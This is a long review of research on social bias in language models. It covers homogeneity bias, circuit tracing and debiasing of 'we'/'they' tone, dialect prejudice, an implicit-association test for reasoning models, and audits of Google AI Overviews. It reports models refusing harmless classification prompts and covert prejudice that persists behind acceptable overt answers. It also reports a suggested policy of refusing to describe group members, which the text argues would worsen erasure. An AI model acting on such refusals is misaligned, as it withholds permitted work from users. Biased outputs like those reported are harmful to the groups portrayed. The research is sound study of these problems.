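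Models may recognise these differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether group membership mattered before answering. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But giving a model the right answer to the first question did not always improve its final answer, so defaulting to equal treatment can't be the only problem.

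Some of the "correct" answers are also matters of opinion. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts. A model may detect the difference and still answer no, because the answer also depends on whether recruitment is the right remedy. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept this and therefore separate questions of fact from questions of value.

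They didn't test prompts that leave open whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it should be, such as "Describe an Asian woman." If a model describes her as an immigrant's daughter with demanding parents, it might be reflecting common experiences, repeating a cliché, or both. Neither of their scores can distinguish these possibilities, because the prompt has no correct answer to count.

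Ghosal and colleagues sensibly propose that models should portray queer people in the full range of human situations, and differently from other people only where there is a documented difference in their lives. For example, queer employees in India are more likely to face discrimination at work, so a story about workplace discrimination there should reflect that, but a chat about a deadline doesn't need to mention it.

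The rule still doesn't specify how often a difference should come up. Suppose 30 per cent of gay employees in some country have faced discrimination at work. A model that mentions discrimination in 60 per cent of their conversations clearly exaggerates. But 30 per cent would probably be too high as well, because people who have faced discrimination don't raise it every time they talk to a supervisor. Researchers can't get the right figure from statistics about people's lives. They would need to know what queer employees talk about at work, but *Unequal Voices* compares models' texts only with one another.

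What people write about themselves is a better guide, but they leave out what they take for granted and may write differently for a researcher than for a friend. Some people also need help to take part in such a study. Wu and colleagues interviewed ten carers and professionals about a system that creates personas of people with Down syndrome, and found that even defining a stereotype was difficult. Carers can notice mistakes that a programmer would miss, but they may not want the same portrayal as the person they care for.

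Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model could sometimes refuse to describe an imagined member of a group, since it can't do so without stereotypes. Refusing may be reasonable when the request contains only a group label. But refusing as a general policy would worsen the omissions that Shieh and colleagues found, because a model that avoids writing about marked groups will write its stories about unmarked ones.

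## Measurements of how alike a model makes group members seem

Homogeneity bias means making the members of one group seem more alike than those of another. A model shows this bias if, for example, it tells nearly the same story about every Black woman but gives its White characters varied lives. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) was the first large-scale study to look for it in a chatbot. The paper cites studies in which people who saw more variety in a group were less prejudiced against that group.

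### Turning similarity into a number

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 30-word texts about eight groups, one for each combination of four races or ethnicities (African, Asian, Hispanic and White American) and two genders. They used 13 formats, including biographies, social media profiles and horror stories. They collected 500 texts for each group in each format, or 52,000 in total.

They then converted each text into a sentence embedding, which is like a word embedding but represents a whole passage, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity.

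Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first for how much a text is about hardship and the second for how much it is about cooking. Text A is (4, 3), text B is (3, 4) and text C is (0, 5). All three arrows have a length of 5, so:

similarity(A, B) = (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96

similarity(A, C) = (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.60

similarity(B, C) = (3 × 0 + 4 × 5) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.80

The average for the three texts is 0.79. If C were another mixture of hardship and cooking, the average would be higher, and the group would count as more homogeneous. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning on their own.

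Lee and colleagues compared each text only with others about the same group in the same format. Each set of 500 texts makes 124,750 pairs, and the whole study had almost 13 million. The most similar pair of stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice". In one, the hero "shattered" stereotypes with his compassion, and in the other he "defied" them with his intelligence and compassion.

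### The size of the gap

Texts about all three minority groups were more alike than texts about White Americans, and texts about women were very slightly more alike than texts about men. The table gives each gap in standard deviations of the similarity scores:

| Comparison | Gap | How often the first group's pair is more alike |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans and White Americans | 0.33 | 59 in 100 |
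| Asian Americans and White Americans | 0.31 | 59 in 100 |
| Hispanic Americans and White Americans | 0.18 | 55 in 100 |
| Women and men | 0.037 | 51 in 100 |

To get the last column, imagine drawing one pair of texts about each group at random. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the chance that the first pair is the more similar one is:

chance = Φ(gap ÷ √2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For African Americans, Φ(0.33 ÷ 1.41) = 0.59. The figures are approximate because the actual spreads were unequal. Even so, a reader who saw one pair from each group would be unlikely to notice the largest gap.

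The gender gap came almost entirely from texts about Hispanic Americans. Texts about Hispanic women were 0.12 standard deviations more alike than texts about Hispanic men, while texts about White women and White men did not differ in how alike they were.

### Whether hardship explains it

Lee and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5's texts by main topic. Hardship and adversity was the main topic in 42 per cent of the texts about African Americans, 26 per cent of those about Asian Americans, 19 per cent of those about Hispanic Americans and 4 per cent of those about White Americans. Stories about overcoming barriers resemble one another, so the difference in topic could have produced the whole result.

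The researchers therefore told the model not to mention discrimination, hardship or adversity. The gaps remained, at 0.15 for African Americans, 0.16 for Asian Americans and 0.30 for Hispanic Americans. They also remained when every story was about a chef preparing a special meal for a loved one.

The texts about White Americans were more concentrated by topic. Each group's five most common topics covered 70 per cent of the texts about White Americans, 57 per cent of those about Asian Americans and 54 per cent of those about Hispanic Americans. The extra variety in the texts about White Americans must come from something finer than topic, such as plot details or sentence structure. This makes the finding harder to interpret, because two stories with similar sentence structures don't necessarily make their characters seem alike.

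### Millions of overlapping pairs

The study's statistical tests make the gaps look more certain than they are. Each text belongs to 499 pairs, so a single odd story lowers 499 scores, but the analysis treats those scores as independent. With 13 million scores, almost any difference will be statistically significant.

A cautious calculation based on the number of texts gives a margin of error of about 0.03 for the gap between African and White Americans and 0.02 for the gender gap. Both gaps are larger than their margins, so chance is unlikely to explain either. The gender gap is still small, though. The calculation also assumes the same 13 formats, and a different set could give different results.

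A later paper, *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4* (Lee, 2025), reports two series of tests that both included the model's default settings. At those settings, the gap between Black and White Americans was 0.25 in one series and 0.16 in the other. The reported standard errors were only 0.0018, so the two gaps should have been almost identical. Unless the model changed between series, the real uncertainty must be much larger than reported.

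### The label "White American"

People seldom describe a character as a "White American man", and the phrase had an odd effect on the stories GPT-3.5 wrote. In a random sample of 20 stories about such men, seven mention privilege. In one story the man sits alone reflecting on it, in another he watches the sunset and vows to be an ally, and in a third the model gave the character white hair.

Lee and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too low. If the label narrows what the model writes about White people, stories that leave their race unstated should be even more varied. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some support for this by comparing prompts that name a culture with prompts that only imply it. Naming the culture made the answers more alike in nearly every comparison for Bengali, French, Russian and Turkish,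 but made little difference for English. The argument is plausible, but testing it would require stories about "a man" with no race given, which the original study didn't include.

### Bias in the measuring tool

The program that produces the embeddings also learned from human text. If it learned stereotypes about Black people, it might place two different stories about them close together, and researchers would mistake the program's bias for the chatbot's.

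In the original study, the racial gaps appeared with all seven versions of the embedding method and hardly changed when the researchers deleted the words for race and gender from the texts. But the seven versions came from related programs, which may share a bias. The results for gender among Asian and White Americans also varied by version, with women more alike in some and men more alike in others.

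Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*, tested for homogeneity bias without using embeddings. They asked GPT-4 to complete sentences about 18 everyday situations with a word or short phrase, such as the sport that "an American person named Tanisha" is playing. They used 15 names for each of the eight groups. They then calculated the probability that two random answers would differ, the same measure that Linville and colleagues had used for people's impressions of groups.

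There was no consistent gap by race or gender. Averaged over the 18 situations, the probability was 0.54 for Black names, 0.53 for Hispanic names, 0.51 for White names and 0.50 for Asian names. GPT-4 gave White people a wider range of sports but Black people a much wider range of ways to get to work.

Replacing "person" with "individual", a trivial change in wording, also seemed to change most of the results, but Lee and Lai's standard for counting a result as the same was probably too strict. Only 7 of 72 group comparisons met it, although they had expected about 60 to do so. The margins of error seem to reflect the number of times a computer resampled the data, not the amount of data, so almost any repeat would have looked like a failure. For sports, the plausible ranges were 0.57 to 0.75 for Black names and 0.64 to 0.79 for White names. These ranges overlap heavily, yet the analysis treats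 the difference as large and precisely measured.

Lee and Lai suggest that the earlier gap may have come from the embedding programs. Their experiment can't establish this, because it also removed plot, style and the choice of subject, which are where stories can be most repetitive. When they used more general prompts that didn't specify the situation, GPT-4's answers were consistently more varied for men than for women. Race still made no consistent difference. The safest conclusion is that homogeneity bias depends on the task, and that a gap in short stories doesn't show that a model associates a group with fewer sports, jobs or foods.

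### Other settings and other models

Lee's 2025 study used faces instead of labels or names. GPT-4o mini wrote 50-word stories about 60 computer-generated faces, which came in pairs that differed mainly in whether people saw them as Black or White. Using faces avoided the odd phrase "White American", though the analysis still relied on embeddings.

Lee also varied the temperature, or randomness, of the model's output. These are the gaps in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning that stories about Black people or women were more alike:

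| Temperature | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White Americans | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Women and men | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

A second setting, top p, limits the model to the most likely words. It changed the size of the gaps but not their direction, and 19 of the 20 tests showed the expected bias. The exception, race at a temperature of 2, probably means little, since text at such a high temperature often stops making sense. Changing the temperature isn't a good remedy either, because raising it from 1 to 1.5 nearly removed the racial gap but slightly widened the gender gap.

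The gender gap was also larger than the racial gap at the default settings, whereas the first study found the opposite. The two studies used different models, prompts and ways of indicating a group, so it's unclear which difference caused the reversal. Whatever the cause, the figure of 0.037 isn't a reliable estimate of how language models in general treat women.

*Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain* (2025) tested whether homogeneity bias arises because a model has fewer plausible next words to choose from when it writes about a marginalised group, which would make its stories repetitive. The researchers measured uncertainty about the next word in six models as they wrote stories about four groups, and concluded that it does not explain the bias.

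Other researchers have found similar patterns with different tasks. When Lutz and colleagues had five models describe themselves as imagined people, the descriptions varied least in meaning for nonbinary personas and were among the most varied for male ones. They also varied less for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas than for those of other racial groups. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared personas with real Americans and also found more sameness in models' texts about minorities.

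The effect therefore appears in most tests of longer text, across several models and three ways of indicating a group. It is usually small and varies in size. It hasn't appeared consistently in tests that don't use embeddings, which is still the strongest reason to doubt it.

### Sameness in everything models write

Language models give similar answers even on subjects that have nothing to do with social groups. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' answers to open-ended prompts were, and on average about 70 per cent of the similarity scores were above 0.8. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which different chatbots gave highly similar answers to creative tasks. Homogeneity bias might be only one more example of this general tendency.

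High similarity scores can exaggerate the problem, however. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that two answers to the same prompt share a language, a topic and an approximate length, which raises their similarity even if their ideas differ. For example, one metaphor might compare time to a river and another to a thief. The paper argues that such pairs are the right baseline, and that their shared features account for much of a similarity score of about 0.7.

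The same caution applies to the stories about White American men. Ten random pairs had similarities between 0.81 and 0.91, though their plots ranged from running marathons to moving to a rural village. A score of 0.85 therefore means little by itself, and only the difference between groups is informative.

General repetitiveness alone can't produce that difference, because it affects every group. In the inkblot test by Zhao and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o mini's answers for individuals from different groups were nearly as alike as its answers within one group. But repetitiveness could enlarge a small difference already in the training text. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on the most common patterns in its training data and weakens or drops the rest.

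Suppose human writers spread their stories about White people evenly over four plots, with 25 per cent each. Their stories about Black people are slightly less even, with 40 per cent about hardship and 20 per cent for each of the other plots. The chance that two stories about the same group have different plots is 0.75 for White people and 0.72 for Black people. Now suppose the model exaggerates common plots by squaring each share and rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent:

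| | Hardship | Each other plot | Chance of different plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people, in the training text | 25% | 25% | 0.75 |
| White people, in the model's text | 25% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Black people, in the training text | 40% | 20% | 0.72 |
| Black people, in the model's text | 57% | 14% | 0.61 |

The model applied the same rule to both groups, but the gap grew from 0.03 to 0.14. General repetitiveness and homogeneity bias can therefore both be part of the explanation. None of the studies shows how much amplification occurs in practice. Lee and colleagues didn't compare GPT-3.5's texts with human-written texts about the same groups, so the gap they found could be larger or smaller than the one in human writing.

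More varied stories wouldn't solve every problem of representation. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on variety in models' output, distinguishes stereotyping from erasure, in which a group hardly appears unless the prompt names it. A model could write varied stories about Asian women when asked and still leave them out of all its other stories.

### Status or distance from the writer

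Linville's explanation, that people see outsiders as alike because they know them less well, doesn't apply directly to a model, which has no ingroup. Lee notes that the distinction between ingroups and outgroups is "less applicable" to such systems. Lorenzi-Cioldi's explanation, based on group status, fits better, since the groups with more uniform texts were racial minorities and women.

Linville's explanation could still apply to the people who wrote the training text. If most of them were White and wrote about other groups without knowing them well, a model could reproduce their view of those groups without having an ingroup. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model writes more varied text about groups that appear more often in its training text, which resembles the familiarity explanation in people.

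Comparing American racial groups does little to separate these explanations, because White Americans have higher status, are more numerous and probably wrote more of the text. Comparing women with men is a better test of group size, since women are about half the population, but writers may still mention women less often. Status also doesn't predict the order of the minority groups, which changed when the researchers banned stories about hardship. Lee and colleagues propose training two otherwise equivalent models, one of them on text balanced by race or gender. If balancing the amount of text removed the gap, status alone would be a poor explanation.

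## Experiments on where the pattern sits in a model and whether training removes it

Training two large models to compare them, as Lee and colleagues propose, would be expensive. Researchers more often start from a finished model. Some trace which of its internal connections affect the tone of sentences about "us" and "them", and others train it a little further to see whether the gap in tone closes. If it does, the extra training may have removed the association between group and tone from the model, or it may only have changed the model's answers to the kind of prompt researchers check.

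### Tracing tone through a model

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a block that transforms the result. These parts send signals (lists of numbers) to later parts, and researchers call each connection between two parts an edge. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama and colleagues counted 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small and 542,257 in Llama 3 8B, and looked for the ones that most affect the tone of the next word.

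The experiment used 660 prompts, made by putting each of 165 identities, such as liberals, nurses, Hindus and Lakers fans, into four sentence patterns. For liberals, one prompt was "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and the other three ended in "People like us are so", "We tend to" and "We deserve".

Their method is called edge attribution patching. The model first reads a clean prompt, and the researchers score the words it is likely to produce next, using the same happiness dictionary as in their earlier study:

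tone score = probability of happy words − probability of unhappy words

Suppose the happy words have a total probability of 0.30 and the unhappy ones 0.05, which gives a score of 0.25. The model next processes a corrupted prompt, which is the clean prompt with one detail changed. One version replaces "liberals" with the meaningless "abc", and another replaces "We" with "They". The model then processes the clean prompt again, but with the signal on one edge replaced by the signal from the corrupted prompt. If the score falls to 0.22, that edge changed the score by 0.03.

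Repeating the swap for half a million edges would take too long, so the researchers estimated each difference:

estimated difference = |sensitivity × (clean signal − corrupted signal)|

The sensitivity, or gradient, is how much the tone score changes for each very small change in the signal reaching the receiving part. A computer can calculate it for all the edges at once. The estimate is less reliable for large swaps because it assumes the score keeps changing at the same rate.

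### How concentrated the pattern is

In all four models, the edges with the highest estimates were mainly in the middle and late layers. Removing the top 5 per cent of edges eliminated at least 90 per cent of the attribution score in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3. Prama and colleagues conclude that a small fraction of the edges accounts for most of the pattern.

The models' behaviour changed much less than the attribution scores suggest. When the researchers swapped the signals on the top 5 per cent of edges, the bias score fell by 6 per cent in GPT-2 Small and by 35 per cent in Llama 3, where 5 per cent is about 27,000 edges. When they kept only the 30 highest-ranked edges, the tone score for "we" prompts differed from the full model's by 61 to 86 per cent.

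It's also unclear what these edges do. The main results come from the "abc" prompts, which still contain the word "We", so these results show where naming a group affects the tone, not where the difference between "we" and "they" does.

Another problem is that the researchers searched for the source of the gap with a measure that didn't show it. They expected more positive text after "we" prompts, but in all four models the next word was more positive after "they" prompts. Llama 2's tone scores, for example, were 0.246 after "they" prompts and 0.175 after "we" prompts. The expected gap appeared only when the models wrote 30 tokens, in a smaller test with 75 pairs of prompts per model.

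They also checked whether swapping signals harmed the models in other ways. One check was HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a short text. The table shows the percentage falls after swapping the top 1 per cent of edges, or an equal number of random ones:

| Model | Bias score, top edges | Bias score, random edges | HellaSwag, top edges | HellaSwag, random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
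| GPT-2 Small | 3.2 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8 | 5.7 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.4 | 6.3 | 64.2 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.6 | 9.9 | 54.0 | 50.4 |

The top edges affected the bias score two to four times as much as random ones, so the method did find relevant edges. But the swaps also badly damaged the models' general ability. Prama and colleagues describe the bias as "entangled" with ordinary language processing, which would mean that nobody could remove it without harming that processing too.

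The edges involved in bias may also matter for language, but random edges did about as much damage, probably because swapping hundreds or thousands of signals at once breaks a model whichever edges they travel along. The experiment shows that this is a bad way to remove bias, but not that the edges involved in bias are unusually important for language.

The four models are also small or old by current standards. The newest, Llama 3, dates from 2024. All four are base models, so the results don't show what tuning does inside a chatbot.

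### Tuning the gap away

In their 2025 study of "we" and "they" sentences, Prama and colleagues had already tried to close the gap with further training, a method they called ingroup–outgroup neutralisation. They collected 3,000 sentences that GPT-4.1 had rated as strongly biased, had the model judge whether each was moral, and then generated a more balanced version of each judgement.

The researchers used these judgements in two ways. They trained models to respond to a sentence with the balanced judgement, and they used a technique called direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer (here, the balanced judgement) relative to a rejected one. These are the scores on GPT-4.1's scale from 0 to 100, for models with no persona:

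| Model | Solidarity before | Solidarity after | Hostility before | Hostility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 64.1 | 22.6 | 75.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-2 | 68.7 | 21.4 | 65.7 | 24.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 64.5 | 20.0 | 56.7 | 27.3 |

Putting examples in the prompt worked much less well. With three examples, Llama 2 still scored 49.9 for solidarity and 59.9 for hostility.

These are large reductions, but GPT-4.1 helped to create the training data and also scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to write in a style that GPT-4.1 rates as neutral. On the happiness dictionary, a more independent measure, the gap between "we" and "they" fell from 0.47 points to 0.05. But the 0.47 appears to come from the five newer models in the first part of the study, which the researchers didn't retrain, so some of the fall could be a difference between models.

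After the training, the words that appeared only in "we" sentences included "family-owned", "services" and "announce", and those only in "they" sentences included "cute" and "popular". The "we" sentences sound like company announcements, which fits the suspicion that self-promotion on the web explains part of the original gap. The training seems to have made the two kinds of sentence similar in tone but not in subject.

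It also reduced hostility in political personas. Llama 2's hostility score when playing a conservative fell from 95.6 to 35.5, which could make the persona a less accurate stand-in for real partisans.

One open model, OLMoE, had low scores without any of this training (20.0 for solidarity and 12.7 for hostility). Prama and colleagues attribute this to its training text, which they say contained no social media. That would fit the experiment in which Hu and colleagues widened the gap by training models on partisan tweets. But OLMoE also differs from the other models in size and design, and its training text did include a large collection of web pages.

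The later study by Prama and colleagues examined how neutralisation changes a model internally. In GPT-2 Small, 98 per cent of the 300 most important edges were the same before and after. The old pathway may have survived, with only its effect on the output changed, but the same edges could also be carrying different signals. In Llama 3, none of the top 300 edges for "we" prompts remained, though 84 per cent did when the researchers ranked the edges for "we" and "they" prompts together.

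As a comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the prompts. Llama 2 then kept only 2 per cent of its top edges for "we" prompts. Since even unrelated training can change which edges rank highest, a change in the ranking is not evidence that training has removed a bias. A stable ranking also isn't good evidence that the bias remains.

### Dialect and open prejudice

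Researchers can also check whether tuning removes a prejudice by testing for it without naming the group. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), by Hofmann and colleagues, does this by comparing African American English with Standard American English. A pair of sentences might be "He be working late" and "He usually works late", which mean the same thing, but the first uses a form of "be" typical of African American English.

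The method, matched guise probing, comes from research on people, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects and describe the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in the two dialects and asked about the people who produced them. The prompts never mentioned race, so any difference in the answers had to come from the dialect. The researchers used "covert" for the associations they found this way and "overt" for those that appeared when a prompt named Black people.

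The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, they also chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect. The job result could partly reflect real inequality in employment, which a model might use to guess a speaker's occupation. That wouldn't explain the trial result, because a defendant's dialect is no reason for a harsher sentence.

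Larger models were no better in this respect. Training on human feedback widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes, because it improved what models wrote when Black people were explicitly mentioned but not their judgements of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues describe this as making the models better at hiding racist attitudes.

The word "hide" implies an intention that the experiment doesn't demonstrate. A simpler explanation is that raters notice insults but not patterns spread over many answers, such as a model assigning worse jobs to speakers of one dialect. This would also explain positive stereotypes. Whatever the explanation, the experiment is strong evidence that good answers to questions about a named group don't show that a prejudice has gone.

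*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) extends the method by having models rate the writers of matching tweets on a scale. Some prompts contained one tweet and others contained both, and some also named the dialect. The bias was larger when models compared the tweets side by side. Testing one text at a time may therefore miss a bias that would matter when, for example, an employer asks a chatbot to choose between two applicants.

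### A sorting test for reasoning models

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people, who may not admit to a prejudice or even know that they have one. The Implicit Association Test therefore measures speed. In the race version, people sort faces and words with two keys. At first, White faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces share a key with unpleasant ones, and then the pairings switch. People are usually slower after the switch, which psychologists take as a sign that the first pairings come to mind more easily.

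*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) adapted the test for models that write out intermediate steps before answering. It counted the tokens in these steps instead of timing the answers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted the paper in July 2026, according to Lai's Diversity Science Lab, and has since published it.

In the September 2025 version of the preprint, each prompt listed the words for two groups and two categories, such as men, women, career and family. It then gave a rule for sorting them, which followed the stereotype in half of the prompts, with men under "career" and women under "family", and reversed it in the other half. The model then had to classify a single word, such as "Steve". The rule always determined the right answer, so the task never required an opinion about men or women.

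There were ten such tests. Three paired White and Black names with pleasant and unpleasant words, three were about gender, and one each was about age and illness. The remaining two contrasted flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons. This is how many of the ten showed a significant difference in each direction:

| Model | More tokens when the rule reversed the association | No clear difference | More tokens when the rule followed it |
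|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B (Alibaba) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3 | 0 | 7 |

On average, o3-mini used 53 per cent more tokens when the rule reversed the association. It showed nine significant effects, moderate to large in size (d = 0.53 to 1.26), while DeepSeek-R1 showed eight smaller ones (d = 0.12 to 0.72). Claude showed the usual pattern for flowers, instruments and age, but not for race, gender or illness.

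Some models also refused to answer, almost always in the tests about race. Claude refused 21 per cent of all its prompts, gpt-oss 19 per cent and o3-mini 6 per cent. Most of Claude's refusals (84 per cent) came when the rule matched Black names with unpleasant words. Most of o3-mini's (85 per cent) came when the rule matched Black names with pleasant words and White names with unpleasant ones.

Lee and Lai find o3-mini's refusals particularly worrying because they suppress answers that contradict a stereotype. But both versions of the rule call one group's names unpleasant, and the model may have been refusing to do that to White names. Its reasoning wasn't available to check. The main analysis leaves out all refusals. Because refusals tend to be long, including them would have made o3-mini's racial effects larger.

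### Whether longer reasoning shows bias or corrects it

In *When AI Hesitates* (2026), Lai treats the number of tokens as a measure of effort and says the models took longer to process information that defied stereotypes, "just like humans". On this interpretation, a model has learned to connect men with careers, so a rule that puts men under "family" takes more effort to follow.

In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a reasoning model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it reads a question, and tends to reason for too long when its later steps contradict that guess. The extra tokens could therefore come from a conflict between an early guess of "career" for "Steve" and a rule that requires "family".

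All five models also used more tokens when they had to classify flowers as unpleasant, so the conflict need not involve prejudice. The models may need more steps for any instruction that contradicts common usage. In that case, the extra tokens would still be evidence that the models have learned to associate men with careers, but not that they rate women less favorably. The tests with pleasant and unpleasant words are closer to the ranking involved in othering.

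Extra reasoning might also be an attempt to correct a bias. This is plausible for Claude, which used more tokens when the rule followed a racial or gender stereotype, as if such rules needed more checking. Lee and Lai think safety training is the likely cause, but they leave the question open. Claude's reasoning often discussed bias, and about 16 per cent of its answers included "IAT", the abbreviation for the Implicit Association Test. But the abbreviation appeared nearly three times as often when the rule reversed the association, which is where Claude usually reasoned less. Recognising the test therefore can't easily explain the extra reasoning.

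If reasoning corrects bias, models should give less stereotyped answers when they reason than when they don't. Other researchers have tested this by looking at the answers, such as whether a model places "Julia" or "Ben" next to "home". *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning reduced such bias by up to 91 per cent in some settings, though the effect depended on the model and the type of bias. Jia, Wen and colleagues tested ten models in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) and found no significant reduction. Reasoning probably corrects some stereotyped answers in some models, but it may not in others.

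Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research in which deleting half of a model's written reasoning hardly affected its performance. If many of the steps make no difference to the answer, a higher token count doesn't necessarily mean the model did more useful work.

The human test is also open to different interpretations. *New study challenges the core assumption* (Dolan, 2026) reports on an analysis of about 109,000 sessions, which suggests that people's scores depend more on a conscious effort to avoid mistakes than on automatic prejudice. Similar results in people and models therefore don't settle what either result means.

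Lee and Lai suggest repeating their test with a much lower limit on tokens, which could help separate the explanations. If models then made more mistakes under the reversed rule, they probably needed the extra steps to overcome a learned association. If they still answered correctly, the extra steps were probably unnecessary. A second control could replace "career" and "family" with two invented words. Any remaining difference between the two rules could not come from a stereotype about work.

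## Audits of deployed systems and studies of their readers

Most of the experiments so far tested language models with prompts that researchers designed. The public mostly uses models through products such as chatbots and search engines, which can add web pages, hidden instructions and filters. A product may therefore treat groups differently than its underlying model does. An example appeared at the top of Google's search results in August 2026.

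### Google's advice on being alone with someone

Google's AI Overviews are short answers that a language model writes from web pages and that appear above the usual links. A Reddit user noticed that searches about being alone with somebody gave very different answers depending on where that person came from. Tangermann and Christian (2026) repeated the experiment in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. Their search for "I'm alone with an African" returned advice to lock the door, move to a safe place and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. The answer included a caveat that being alone with another person is only a concern if you feel threatened, followed by more advice about emergency calls and leaving the area. Euronews (2026) reported that the search about a Briton returned a suggestion to make a cup of tea.

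The French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a similar comparison on 23 August. Saliou (2026) quotes the two answers in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*. The answer about an Italian recommended enjoying Italian charm while listening to your intuition if you felt unsafe, whereas the answer about an Algerian gave the police phone number in its second sentence.

None of these answers contains an insult, and calling the police is reasonable for anyone in danger. The othering appears only when the answers are compared, because they present the Italian as pleasant company and the Algerian as a possible attacker.

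A higher crime rate among people from one country would not by itself justify the warnings. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people from one country and 3 in 10,000 from another would attack somebody they were alone with. The second rate is three times the first, but 9,997 out of 10,000 people from the second country are still harmless, so sensible advice would be the same for both.

According to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026), Google told the website Futurism, which had published Tangermann and Christian's report, that the results "aren't what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. Google also pointed to the word "alone" in the searches. That word may explain why safety advice appeared at all, but the searches about Britons and Italians contained it too.

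A few weeks earlier, Google had explained a similar problem differently. People had compared its answers to "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a Black doctor. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports that Google blamed the websites behind the answer. Those pages may well have differed, but Google's software chose and summarised them, and users saw one answer rather than a collection of other people's opinions.

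It's unclear how well the August repairs worked. Le Fil IA's *Gemini est-elle raciste… ou simplement moins hypocrite que nous ?* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote and nobody read before publication, says the same searches gave neutral answers a few days later. On 2 October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported the pattern again. The answer about a Belarusian suggested ways to have a nice time, while the one about an Avar, from a mostly Muslim people of the Caucasus, recommended assessing the threat and finding a crowded place. This is a single report from a tabloid with Russian state funding, but its finding would make sense if Google had fixed the best-known searches first.

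### How much the screenshots prove

The search researcher Bhaskar Mitra also got a warning from Google's AI Overview after typing "am alone with a muslim", but not after replacing "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu". In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026) adds that other people reported harmful answers about other religions. Search results vary with place, time and user, and the model may also choose its words partly at random.

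Each screenshot is a single observation. Suppose a warning appears in 30 per cent of searches, whatever the nationality. Someone who searches once for an Italian and once for an Algerian will get a warning for the Algerian but not the Italian 21 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.3). People are also more likely to post that result than two matching answers.

Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation, because reports in several countries described the same kind of difference. Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026) mentions a test by the German broadcaster DW that found different answers for Indians and other nationalities. But these testers had already heard about the problem and chose which groups to try. The reports show that the warnings occurred, and probably that they followed a pattern, but not how often users saw them.

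Saliou also put such questions to Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. To varying degrees, all three seemed to favour the Western nationalities she tried and to disfavour several African ones. All three also presented *gitans*, a French word for Roma people, as dangerous from the start. This was a journalist's test rather than a statistical study, but its results make it harder to blame Google's search software alone.

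In a systematic audit, researchers ask the same questions about every group and count all the answers. Liu, Bono and Pierri (2025) did this for the search engine Baidu and two commercial models, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen, in *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies*. They asked six Chinese versions of questions such as "Why are [group] so…" about 240 groups, and collected the search engine's suggested endings and up to ten endings per question from each model.

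The Baidu search engine and the language model Qwen produced negative endings more often than the language model Ernie. The models gave a wider range of answers than the search engine, with a median of 38 different endings per group for Qwen, 32 for Ernie and 12 for Baidu. But the researchers discarded about 72 per cent of Baidu's suggestions, mostly because they didn't follow the question, which left far fewer endings to count.

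The question also implies that the group has some striking trait, so a model has to name one to complete it. The completion reveals an association, but not whether the model would mention it without such a prompt. Asking for a story constrains the output less.

### Stories in ten languages

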